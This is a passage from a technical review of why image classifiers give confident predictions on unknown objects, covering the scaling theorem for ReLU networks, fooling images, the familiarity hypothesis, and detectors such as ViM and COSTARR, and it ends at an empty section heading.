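A classifier that rejects a strange-looking cat may still give high confidence to a fox, or to an image that shows no object at all. One cause is extrapolation. Training did not determine what the logits should be for an image far from all the training images, so they may be far apart, which gives high confidence. This should produce the most confident mistakes on images that look nothing like the training images. Shared features can cause the same error on ordinary photographs, when the network computes almost the same features for an unknown object as for a known class. In that case, the most confident mistakes should be on close relatives of the known classes.

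### Scaling an image until the network is certain

Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes. The proof goes as follows:

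1. For a given image, some units output zero and the rest pass their input on. While that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so the logits are linear in the pixels: $z(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ has one row $v_c$ for each class and $a$ has one constant for each class. Each pattern holds in one region of the space of possible inputs, and the number of regions is finite.
2. Multiplying an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. It therefore changes region only a limited number of times and then stays in one region for good.
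3. In that last region, let $k$ be the class whose logit rises fastest along the line. Its lead over another class $c$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_c)^\top x + (a_k - a_c)$. The first part grows with $\alpha$ and the second stays fixed, so the lead grows without limit.

The confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_c)^\top x - (a_k - a_c)}}$$

which tends to 1 because every term in the sum tends to 0. The last step needs a single fastest-rising class. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, and ties then occur only for a negligible set of images. They consider this a very weak condition for a trained network.

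Suppose that in the last region the cat logit is $0.3\alpha - 1$ and the dog logit is $0.1\alpha + 1$. The gap between them grows from 2 at $\alpha = 20$ to 6 at $\alpha = 40$, which raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.998. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence at $\alpha = 40$ to 0.95, but the confidence is back at 0.998 by $\alpha = 70$. Because the gap keeps growing with $\alpha$, no fixed temperature can stop the confidence from approaching 1.

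A radial basis function network behaves differently, because each logit is a sum of functions that peak at the training images and fade with distance. Far from those images, all the logits are close to 0, so the confidence approaches one divided by the number of classes. A ReLU network's high confidence at large distances therefore comes from its linear regions, not from the softmax alone.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum. They tested how far the effect reaches by scaling up random noise until the confidence was 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88%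 of its values past the maximum, so bringing them back into range produces a valid but very odd image that is mostly white.

### Images evolved to fool a network

Four years earlier, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had found valid images that people could not recognise but classifiers labelled with near certainty. Their program altered images at random and kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. One version changed pixels independently, which produced images like television static. Another changed a small formula that computed the colour at each position, which produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

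Both versions, one changing pixels and the other making patterns, soon produced images that looked like no digit but that a network trained on MNIST classified with 99.99% confidence. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds of changing pixels, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 22%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. With patterns, the median was 88% after 5,000 rounds.

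The patterns often contained a recognisable feature of the class. The image classified as a baseball had red stitching on white, the "remote control" had a grid of buttons, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated features, the confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had helped raise it. A fooling image can therefore involve both causes, because it has features of a known class and more copies of them than a photograph would.

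These images lie within the normal pixel range, so the scaling theorem doesn't explain them. They were found by searching for high confidence, which shows that such images exist but not how often an unknown object gets such a score. They are hard to eliminate, at least for digits. Nguyen and colleagues retrained MNIST networks with an extra class for fooling images, but the search still found new ones after many rounds of retraining.

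### Drift towards a constant

Without such a search, outputs often become less certain as images become stranger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that they tend to drift towards one fixed answer, which is close to the best a network could do without looking at the image:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

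Here $N$ is the number of training images and $L$ is the training loss. With cross-entropy, this constant assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels, so ten equally common classes each have a probability of 0.1.

They tested the idea on eight datasets, with shifts that included CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. To measure how unusual a set of images was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training images. The easier the two were to separate, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant.

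Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the size of the features. The weights in each layer respond mainly to the few directions that the training images use. The features of an unusual image lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink as they pass through the later layers. The constants that each layer adds then largely determine the output. In trained networks, those constants alone produced outputs that roughly matched each class's share of the training images.

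However, digits with small changes computed to mislead the network produced larger features, and the outputs moved away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur moved predictions toward the constant as usual, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, raised the predicted age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture, which the noise also produces, as a sign of wrinkles.

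The drift and the scaling theorem can both hold because they concern different changes to an image. In a ReLU network without added constants, making an image ten times as bright makes its logits ten times as large. If an unusual image has small features and a logit gap of 0.5, its confidence is 0.62. At ten times the brightness, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. The proof by Kang and colleagues applies only to inputs of limited size, which excludes such scaling. A rotation or a change of style leaves pixel values in their usual range.

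Kang and colleagues also measured averages over whole test sets, which can hide very confident predictions. If 40% of the images in a set have a confidence of 0.99 and the rest have 0.59, the average is only 0.75. Their tests changed the appearance of known classes, so they don't show how strong the drift is for new classes.

### What training on noise leaves unchanged

If extrapolation explained most of the confidence on unknown objects, training a network to be uncertain far from its data should reduce that confidence. Hein and colleagues tried this with a form of outlier exposure, using noise images that a search had first altered to raise the network's confidence. The table gives the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network before and after this training.

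| Images | Ordinary training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise the confidence | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet photographs, similar classes removed | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Noise training removed nearly all the confidence on noise and most of it on house numbers, but barely changed it on photographs of other objects. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 stayed at about 0.85. A digit network showed the same pattern. Its average confidence fell from 0.49 to 0.10 on grey photographs, but only from 0.82 to 0.75 on handwritten letters, which look much more like digits.

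This suggests that confidence on unknown objects in photographs mostly has another source, though training on noise might also miss other kinds of extrapolation. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) compared the causes more directly. Its experiments found that overlap between the final-layer features of training and OOD images was a bigger cause than extrapolation.

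### Unknown objects with familiar features

Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of these known objects correctly, but an overlap of this kind kept them from detecting dogs as unknown. The overlap can occur even without an obvious resemblance. A small network they trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs "truck" with about the same range of confidence as it did real trucks.

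Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes make similar errors. A ResNet-50's confidence was about as high on photographs in the "Striped" category of Textures, a collection of surface patterns, as on ImageNet's own photographs. None of the logit-based scores did much better than chance at telling the two sets apart. Stripes are probably strong evidence for some known classes, such as zebras. But high confidence is correct for any photograph that shows an actual zebra, so someone would have to check the pictures before counting every case as an error.

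Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks with ImageNet-1K as the familiar images and three sets of unknown ones. FPR95 averaged 66.5% for confidence. It was also over 60% for the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes). With confidence as the score, a ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 77% on ImageNet-OOD, 70% on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist and 66% on Textures.

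FPR95 depends on the familiar images with the lowest scores, so the two thirds of unknown objects that passed did not necessarily receive high confidence. If 6% of the familiar images have a confidence below 0.3, for example, an unknown object at 0.35 passes. Li and colleagues found that networks were less certain about the many ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. When these photographs alone served as the familiar images, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Part of the 66.5% therefore comes from low confidence on familiar images, and the rest from high confidence on unknown ones.

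More training photographs of the known classes may not help a classifier detect unknown objects. Li and colleagues trained a network's last layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and averaged its predictions over the many settings of the weights that fitted the data. With few photographs, these settings gave different predictions, which lowered the averaged confidence for some inputs. With more photographs, the settings converged and detection of unknown objects got worse. The added photographs determined the boundary between the known classes more precisely, but that boundary doesn't separate those classes from unknown objects.

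### Is the remaining error irreducible?

A better familiarity score might still detect differences that confidence does not reflect. To estimate how well any score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ImageNet images and unknown images. They tested it on other images from the same two sets. A real detector never has the unknown images in advance, so they take the oracle's AUROC as the best possible result for a feature-based method and call $1 - \text{AUROC}$ the irreducible error.

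The oracle could not clearly separate the harder sets of unknown images from familiar ones with two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Some of this error remained even with a far larger network. Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, largely because it uses many directions in feature space that do not help. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a given set of unknown images, AUROC on that set rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one of the vision transformers, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so an engineer would have to know what the unknown objects are before choosing the directions.

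This second finding seems sound, but calling the oracle's own error irreducible goes too far. Suppose a single feature places familiar images near 0 and splits unknown images evenly between −3 and 3. A linear rule can only rank the images from low to high or from high to low, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the irreducible error, as defined, is also 0.5. A rule based on the squared distance from 0 separates the two groups perfectly. Mahalanobis distance is such a rule and needs no unknown images, so in this example an ordinary detector outperforms the oracle that is meant to be its upper limit.

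The true limit comes from the rule that ranks images by how much more probable their features are among unknown images than among familiar ones:

$$r(f) = \frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(f)}{p_{\text{ID}}(f)}$$

A linear classifier can at best match this rule, so apart from sampling error, $1 - \text{AUROC}$ for the linear oracle is an upper bound on the irreducible error. Li and colleagues report no nonlinear oracle, so it is unknown how far this bound is above the true value. The difference might be small, because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and linear rules often work well with so many. Training a nonlinear classifier on the same features would be a simple check, though with limited data it could also fall short of the best rule.

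A weaker version of the claim is true. A score cannot separate a dog from a cat if it uses only features that are identical for both, although an earlier layer of the network may still represent the two differently.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to Li and colleagues and describes its results as complementary to theirs. On different tests, it also finds a gap between an oracle and detectors without access to unknown images. But it traces one very poor result to a benchmark mistake that put a training class among the unknown images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some apparent confidence on unknown objects may therefore be correct recognition of known ones.

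### Close relatives of the known classes

If shared features are the main cause, new classes closely related to known ones should be the hardest to detect. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, using 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained some networks on 745 bird species and others on 1,501 insect species. For every other species, they counted the steps up the biological tree to the nearest ancestor it shares with a known species. A new species in a known genus is one step away, a bird from a new order is four, and plants and fungi are seven. The networks had no earlier training on other photographs, so their training included none of the unknown species.

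Species one step away were the hardest to detect. With the maximum logit as the score, the AUROC was 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects, and it generally rose with distance. Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a network classifies a new species, with high confidence, as a similar known one. Extrapolation alone would not predict this, since a new species in a known genus usually looks much like the training photographs.

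Networks trained on species labels detected unknown birds better than networks trained on genus, family or order labels, even when the unknown birds belonged to an order not seen in training. This fits the shared-features explanation, because a network needs more features to separate hundreds of species than to separate a few orders. But species labels also made the networks more accurate on the known birds, and accurate classifiers tend to detect new classes better anyway.

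Lang and colleagues then tried to remove shared features by penalising any that revealed a bird's genus, family or order. This moved the unknown species away from their closest known relatives in feature space, and the AUROC at one step rose to 0.699 for birds and 0.766 for insects. However, training that encouraged the same shared structure raised it about as much, to 0.693 and 0.766, so the gain is weak evidence that removing shared features improved detection. The penalty also made more distant species harder to detect.

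Training on examples of unknown objects has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more closely related to porcupines than to cups.

Biological distance only roughly predicts which images will be familiar to a network. Detection got worse between six steps and seven, even though plants and fungi are the most distant group. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants were often in the background of the training photographs. If so, a photograph of an empty branch could look like a familiar photograph of a bird on a branch, with only the bird missing.

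## When confidence falls, has the classifier noticed something new?

Some unknown objects pass a detector because they share features with a known class. Others get low scores, and Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why. It holds that detectors based on logits succeed mainly because unknown objects lack features that the network has learned, not because the network detects anything novel.

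The classifier of cats and trucks can illustrate the difference. Its cat logit is fur plus whiskers, minus wheel and flat panel, so a typical cat scores 6. Two invented pictures lose 5 points in different ways:

| Picture | Fur, whiskers, wheel, panel | Cat logit | Lost through missing cat features | Lost through evidence against "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
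| Jellyfish | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Toy cat on wheels | 3, 3, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The classifier gives both the jellyfish and the toy a confidence of 0.88. It has no feature for tentacles because no training picture showed any, so the jellyfish scores low for the same reason as the half-hidden cat. Even the toy's wheels match a feature the classifier learned from trucks.

The hypothesis is that the score falls when familiar features are missing and hardly changes when new features appear. Evidence for the first claim doesn't necessarily support the second.

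Dietterich and Guyer began by counting active features. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and held out the other four. On average, about ten features had a value above 1 in pictures of the known classes, compared with about six in pictures of the new ones. The known classes also had more active features at all other thresholds except very low ones. This count fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether the missing activity belongs to the object or its background.

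### Blurring the object

To separate the two, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the outline of each object. They made a heavily blurred copy of each photograph and pasted only the blurred object back into the original, leaving the background sharp. Any feature that changed had to depend at least partly on the object. For feature $j$ and known class $k$, they averaged the change over the $N_k$ photographs of that class:

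$$O_{jk} = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i \in k}\big(f_j(x_i) - f_j(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the photograph with the blurred object. If $O_{jk}$ is above 0.02, the feature is a presence feature, which is higher when the object is visible. If it is below −0.02, the feature is an absence feature, which rises when the object's details disappear. A network can build an absence feature by subtracting the response to a pattern from a constant. The sign of the feature's weight for the class then gives four types:

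| Type | When a known object is blurred, the feature | Weight for the class | Effect on the class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | falls | positive | lowers it |
| Negative absence | rises | negative | lowers it |
| Negative presence | falls | negative | raises it |
| Positive absence | rises | positive | raises it |

A feature that responds to muzzles could be a positive presence feature for the class "dog". A negative absence feature might be high whenever there is no muzzle, and lower the score for "dog".

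If the hypothesis is right, novel objects should affect the logit much as blurring does, mainly through the first two types. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer subtracted each feature's contribution to the class logit on the novel image from its average contribution on known images. For the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, positive presence features accounted for a drop of 6.23 and negative absence features for 1.11. The other two types accounted for only 0.13 and 0.05.

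Across all 857 novel images, positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. In the novel images that scored highest, these features contributed more than in an average known image. The same features therefore explain both which novel objects the detector catches and which it misses. Misses are expected when a network trained to recognize dogs is tested on cats.

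This is good evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second, because the four types depend on how features respond to known objects. A feature that responds only to tentacles would not change when a dog is blurred, so it would count as neutral, outside the four types. Neutral features probably have little effect on the maximum logit, since detection accuracy closely followed the contribution of the positive presence features. But a feature can respond strongly to tentacles and still have little effect on a logit if its weight is near zero. The breakdown therefore explains what lowers the logit, but not whether the network's features contain other evidence of novelty.

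The method also misses features that respond only to an object's outline, which survives the blurring.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit would detect new classes better than Mahalanobis distance. Each class logit gives most weight to the features relevant to that class, whereas Mahalanobis distance weights features by how much they vary over the whole training set, in the same way for every class. They compared four scores by AUROC:

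| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easier new classes | ImageNet, harder new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Confidence | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| DICE | 0.868 | 0.738 | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.733 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet with ten classes, six of which were known in this test. The prediction held in all five tests, but a distance score can fail for other reasons, such as a poor estimate of how the features scatter.

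The DICE results bear more directly on the hypothesis. DICE sets 90% of the final layer's weights to zero, including all the negative ones, and keeps those that contribute most to each class on average. Evidence against a class can no longer lower its logit, yet the AUROC stayed within 0.05 of the maximum logit's in every test. Dietterich and Guyer included DICE to see whether it improved detection, and found little or no gain. The small difference also suggests that positive evidence for the known classes is nearly enough to detect novel images as well as the full logit does.

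The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make it look novel. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 (95% CI 0.642 to 0.700) to 0.540 (95% CI 0.509 to 0.571). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result confirms that a known object can look unfamiliar just because it has lost familiar features. It can't show whether new features would also lower the score, because blurring adds none.

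The third prediction was that training on more classes would improve detection by producing more informative features. Dietterich and Guyer tested their ten-class and ninety-class CIFAR-100 networks on ten other classes. They took the maximum logit over the original ten classes only, so the eighty extra classes could help only through the features. The AUROC was 0.757 for the ten-class network and 0.886 for the ninety-class network.

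The features also became more specialised. With ten classes, most features were active on 30% to 50% of the known images, and none on fewer than 20%. With ninety classes, five of the 384 features were active on at most 2% of the images, although another twenty were active on at least 70%. A feature that responds to only a few kinds of object is less likely to respond to a new one by accident.

This is useful practical advice, but it does little to distinguish the familiarity hypothesis from its rivals. The second network trained on about nine times as many photographs, and some of its extra classes may have been close relatives of the new ones. Someone who thought networks detect novelty directly would also expect better features to help. But the new classes still activated fewer features than the known ones, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.588 even with the richer features.

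Dietterich and Guyer also expected that small, deliberate changes to the pixels could easily raise a novel image's score, and Enevoldsen and colleagues confirmed this for one network on a small dataset.

### When distance beats the logits

The prediction about Mahalanobis distance does not hold in general. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared scores on networks trained on ImageNet-1K. In several cases, scores based on features did much better than those based on logits. They attribute this to information that the final layer discards.

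Suppose the cat-and-truck classifier has a fifth feature, which responds to translucent surfaces. It stays close to 0 for all cats and trucks, and its weight is 0 for both classes. A furry glass ornament with the features (3, 3, 0, 0, 4) gets a cat logit of 6 and a confidence of 0.999994, the same as a typical cat. But no training picture had a value near 4 for the fifth feature.

Wang and colleagues measure such departures with a quantity they call the residual. They find the directions in feature space along which the training images vary most, usually 1,000 of them for a network with about 2,000 features. The residual is the length of whatever part of an image's features lies outside those directions:

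$$r(x) = \lVert f(x) - P f(x) \rVert$$

where $P$ projects the features onto the main directions, after a shift that removes the constants from the logits. In the example, the ornament's residual is 4. Unlike a low logit, a large residual means that the features contain something the training images mostly lacked.

ViM combines the residual with the logits. Written as a familiarity score, it is equivalent to

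$$s_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log\sum_c e^{z_c} - \alpha\, r(x)$$

where the first term is the negative energy, and $\alpha$ makes $\alpha r(x)$ as large on average as the maximum logit over the training images. If the training images have an average maximum logit of 6 and an average residual of 0.5, $\alpha$ is 12. A typical cat then scores about 6 − 6 = 0 and the ornament 6 − 48 = −42.

The table gives AUROC for BiT, a large convolutional network, on four sets of OOD images. OpenImage-O is a varied set that people checked image by image.

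| Score | OpenImage-O | Texture | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.857 | 0.817 | 0.868 | 0.630 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.831 | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.804 |
| Residual | 0.806 | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.816 |
| ViM | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.839 |

Mahalanobis distance was clearly better than the maximum logit on Texture and ImageNet-O, and slightly worse on the other two. Its lead on ImageNet-O is partly because that set consists of pictures chosen to fool OOD detectors. Mahalanobis distance was also ahead on all four sets with a vision transformer, by 0.006 to 0.030, and on average with four other networks, by 0.04 to 0.13.

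The opposite ranking also occurs on ImageNet, where Zöngür and colleagues list an average AUROC of 0.555 for Mahalanobis distance with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.862 for energy. How researchers compute the distance may explain part of the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues included features from earlier layers, the average AUROC for BiT fell from 0.866 to 0.56.

The residual was most useful where the OOD images departed most from the usual directions. Its average was 8.16 on Texture but only 4.65 on iNaturalist, where the AUROC was also lowest. A photograph of an unknown plant seems to activate the same combinations of features as ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a detector has to rely on how strongly the photograph matches a particular class, which the residual doesn't measure.

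These results count against Dietterich and Guyer's claim that detecting missing familiarity appears to be an inherent consequence of learning features without examples of the new classes. They don't refute the narrower familiarity hypothesis, which concerns why scores based on logits work. To illustrate the broader claim, Dietterich and Guyer describe a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens later seemed almost blind to contours in the other direction. The networks in the ViM study were less limited than the kittens, because their features responded to some unfamiliar images in ways that training images rarely produced.

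However, a large residual does not necessarily mean that an image shows a new class. A charcoal drawing of a cat might also produce an unusual combination of features, and the residual alone cannot distinguish the drawing from a photograph of a fox.

### Near classes and far images

Zöngür and colleagues divide the feature space by its effect on the classifier's output. The directions in which the training images vary least, which ViM uses, can still have a strong effect on the logits. Zöngür and colleagues instead factor the final layer's weight matrix:

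$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in feature space, and the entries of $\Sigma$ measure how strongly each one affects the logits. Directions with large entries form the decisive part, and the rest form the insignificant part. The cut-off is the point where the two parts of the training features have about the same average length. The insignificant part includes the directions that don't affect any logit. It usually also includes a direction that raises or lowers all logits together, which doesn't change the softmax output.

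To compare the two parts, Zöngür and colleagues used one score for both, the average cosine similarity between a picture's features and those of the most similar training images. They tested it with a ResNet-50 on near OOD images, which are close to the ImageNet classes, and on far ones, including textures:

| Features used | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive part | 0.702 | 0.763 |
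| All features | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Insignificant part | 0.675 | 0.927 |

On far images, the part that hardly affects the label was much more useful than the part that determines it. The proposed explanation is that training pushes even OOD features towards the directions that separate the known classes, which makes familiar and OOD images hard to tell apart in those directions. Training leaves the other directions largely unchanged, so features in them behave more like those of a random network, which can still distinguish many kinds of image. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

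The difference on near images is small when the score is the same. The decisive part reached an AUROC of 0.849 with another score, which adjusts the activations and then computes the energy. Both the features and the score changed between the 0.675 and 0.849 results, so the increase shouldn't be credited to the decisive part alone. Combining both detectors gave 0.842 on near images and 0.970 on far ones.

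The insignificant part is also more useful in some networks than in others. In MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the insignificant part had an AUROC of 0.964 on textures but only 0.65 to 0.73 on photographs of species, scenes and places.

Together with the ViM results, this suggests that the familiarity hypothesis applies best to novel images that resemble the training classes. An unknown bird produces many of the features that the network uses for known birds, so the main evidence available is how strongly those features match a known class. A close-up of striped cloth can also activate combinations of features that were rare in training, and a detector that uses only the logits misses much of that evidence.

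### What small weights discard

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, offer the attenuation hypothesis to explain why detectors based on logits react only to familiar features. They propose that small weights keep features of other classes from interfering with a class logit, which helps the classifier choose among the known classes, but also hide unexpected feature values that could reveal an unknown object.

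For example, suppose a feature has a weight of 0.05 for "cat". If its value is 2 on typical cats and 12 on some unknown object, the cat logit rises by only 0.5, although the feature is six times as large as usual. A value of 60 would be worse, because it would add 3 to the cat logit and make the unknown object look more familiar.

COSTARR uses the features both before and after weighting. It joins the feature vector $f(x)$ to the products $w_c \odot f(x)$, in which each feature is multiplied by its weight for the predicted class $c$. It then compares the resulting vector $v_c(x)$ with the average $\mu_c$ for correctly labelled training images of that class:

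$$s_{\text{COSTARR}}(x) = \lambda(x)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(v_c(x), \mu_c)\big)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the maximum logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the idea with one ImageNet class. Forty pictures of the class had an average logit of 8.96, and the unknown pictures that the network most confidently assigned to it averaged 8.14. The average COSTARR scores were much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369. The small gap between the logits is not typical of unknown pictures, because these were chosen for the network's high confidence in them.

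They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The results below are for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a recent transformer called Hiera-H, tested on NINCO, a set designed to contain no ImageNet classes. The measure is the area under the open-set classification rate curve, which counts a known picture as a success only if the classifier accepts it and labels it correctly.

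| Score | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| Confidence | 0.664 | 0.760 |
| Similarity of products only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Both, without the logit | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.812 |

Comparing the features with a class average did better than the logit or the confidence in both networks, which supports using the features themselves. The results are weaker evidence that small weights are the cause, because the comparison also changes the score from a weighted sum to a cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the features. The three versions without the logit also choose the label by similarity, so the 0.365 for ResNet-50 may partly reflect wrong labels. A more direct test would apply the same score separately to the features with small weights and to those with large ones.

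COSTARR also questions whether novel objects always produce weaker features. Several studies, including the one by Vaze and colleagues, found shorter feature vectors for unknown objects, while PostMax, an earlier method by Cruz and colleagues, relied on unknown objects having longer ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that the pattern is inconsistent, with some known classes having shorter feature vectors than unknown objects and others having longer ones. Fewer active features may be a common sign of novelty, but the count of ten against six on CIFAR-10 isn't a general rule.

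### Scoring what the network cannot account for

A score computed from a network's final features cannot reflect a feature the network never learned. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, therefore look for novelty in the input. They work on anomaly detection, where all training examples belong to one normal class, such as rockets, and everything else is an anomaly. In their example, airplanes are too similar to rockets in feature space for a familiarity score to reject them.

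Their method uses a B-cos network, which responds strongly only when an input lines up with its weights. For any given image, all the layers of such a network can be combined into a single set of weights, $\theta(x)$, with the same shape as the image. This serves as a summary of what the network used. The novelty score measures how poorly the summary matches the image:

$$G(x) = 1 - \cos\big(\theta(x), x\big)$$

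The score $G(x)$ is 0 if the image and the summary line up perfectly, and higher if much of the image has no counterpart in the summary. For small physical defects, the comparison uses the pixels. For unknown objects, it uses the output of an intermediate layer, because the early layers have already learned a wide range of patterns. Sivaprasad and Fritz then add $G(x)$ to a distance from the nearest normal training images, so an image can count as anomalous because it lacks familiar features or because it contains unexplained ones.

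The paper reports up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult tests, but the overall gain is modest. Its eight published AUROCs average 0.946, against 0.939 for the best earlier method, although the text claims an advantage of more than 2.5%. On MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured products with defects, the score rose from 0.864 to 0.893, but PatchCore, which compares small image patches, had already reached 0.991.

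The method also equates "unexplained" with "novel", which may be a mistake. A network that recognises a cat by its head might leave the sofa, the curtains and the rest of the cat unexplained, though none of them is new. The combined score can still work if the network leaves more unexplained in novel images on average, but a high novelty score for a single picture doesn't establish that it contains an unknown object.

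### How unknown objects borrow familiar features

In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study what happens inside a vision transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites dense features as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Theirs turned 768 features into 7,680 and kept only the 128 largest for each image. They trained it only on ImageNet training images.

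Here, the core features of an ImageNet class are the sparse features with the highest average activation on that class. They are numbers in the network, unlike the visual core features discussed earlier. Different classes shared few core features, except for related classes such as breeds of cat. When the transformer labelled an iNaturalist photograph "plant pot", the core features for plant pots were active, while those for an unrelated class, rosehips, were close to zero. The other OOD sets showed the same pattern.

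The match was incomplete, however. The core features were weaker than on real plant pots, and the profile was flatter. Activity is concentrated in a few core features on a known object and spread more evenly on an unknown one. This supports the familiarity hypothesis in a newer kind of network. It also explains why an unknown object gets a particular label, since both the label and the low score come from a partial match to a known class.

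Oh and colleagues turned the difference into a score. They divide the activations of the core features by their sum, which leaves only the shape of the profile, and measure how far that shape differs from the class average. The score's FPR95 averaged 41.0% over five OOD sets, compared with 63.8% for confidence and 43.4% for the best competing method. Its worst result was 82.4%, on a set of new classes similar to the known ones. With Swin, another transformer, the method did slightly worse than the best competing method.

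The score ignores the overall strength of the core features, so its improvement over confidence suggests that their proportions are also informative. A novel image may have some of the right features in the wrong ratio, like a dog with plenty of fur and few whiskers. But the score uses only the core features of the predicted class, so it can't show whether the network also represents anything specific to the new object. Oh and colleagues did not examine what the individual sparse features respond to.

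Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, asked whether a network produces similar features for different pictures of the same unknown concept. They used two concepts with no ImageNet class, microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. For each concept, they averaged the final features of 100 pictures and measured how far each picture was from that average. In both a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2, rangoli and microscopy images varied much more than pictures of cats, dogs and cars.

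The unfamiliar pictures were also spread across many labels. The ResNet-50's most common label covered only 22% of the rangoli pictures and 15% of the microscopy images. In both networks, the five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of the unfamiliar pictures, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars. This comparison somewhat favours the familiar concepts, because the researchers merged breeds of cat and dog and types of car into broader groups.

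If the networks had a common response to rangoli, or to novelty in general, we would expect more consistent patterns. The scattering fits the idea that the networks respond to whichever familiar features each picture contains. One rangoli might look like a plate and another like a flower. But rangoli may also vary more in appearance than cats do, which could also explain the scattering, and the study did not include an unfamiliar concept that varied about as much in appearance as the familiar ones.

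Pictures of a familiar concept sometimes departed from its usual pattern too. Pictures of Turkish roads differed clearly from the average for Indian roads, but standing cats matched the average for sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did. So the measure responds to some changes in setting as well as to new classes. Ponde and colleagues used 100 pictures per concept and call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive".

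### A cat beside an iguana

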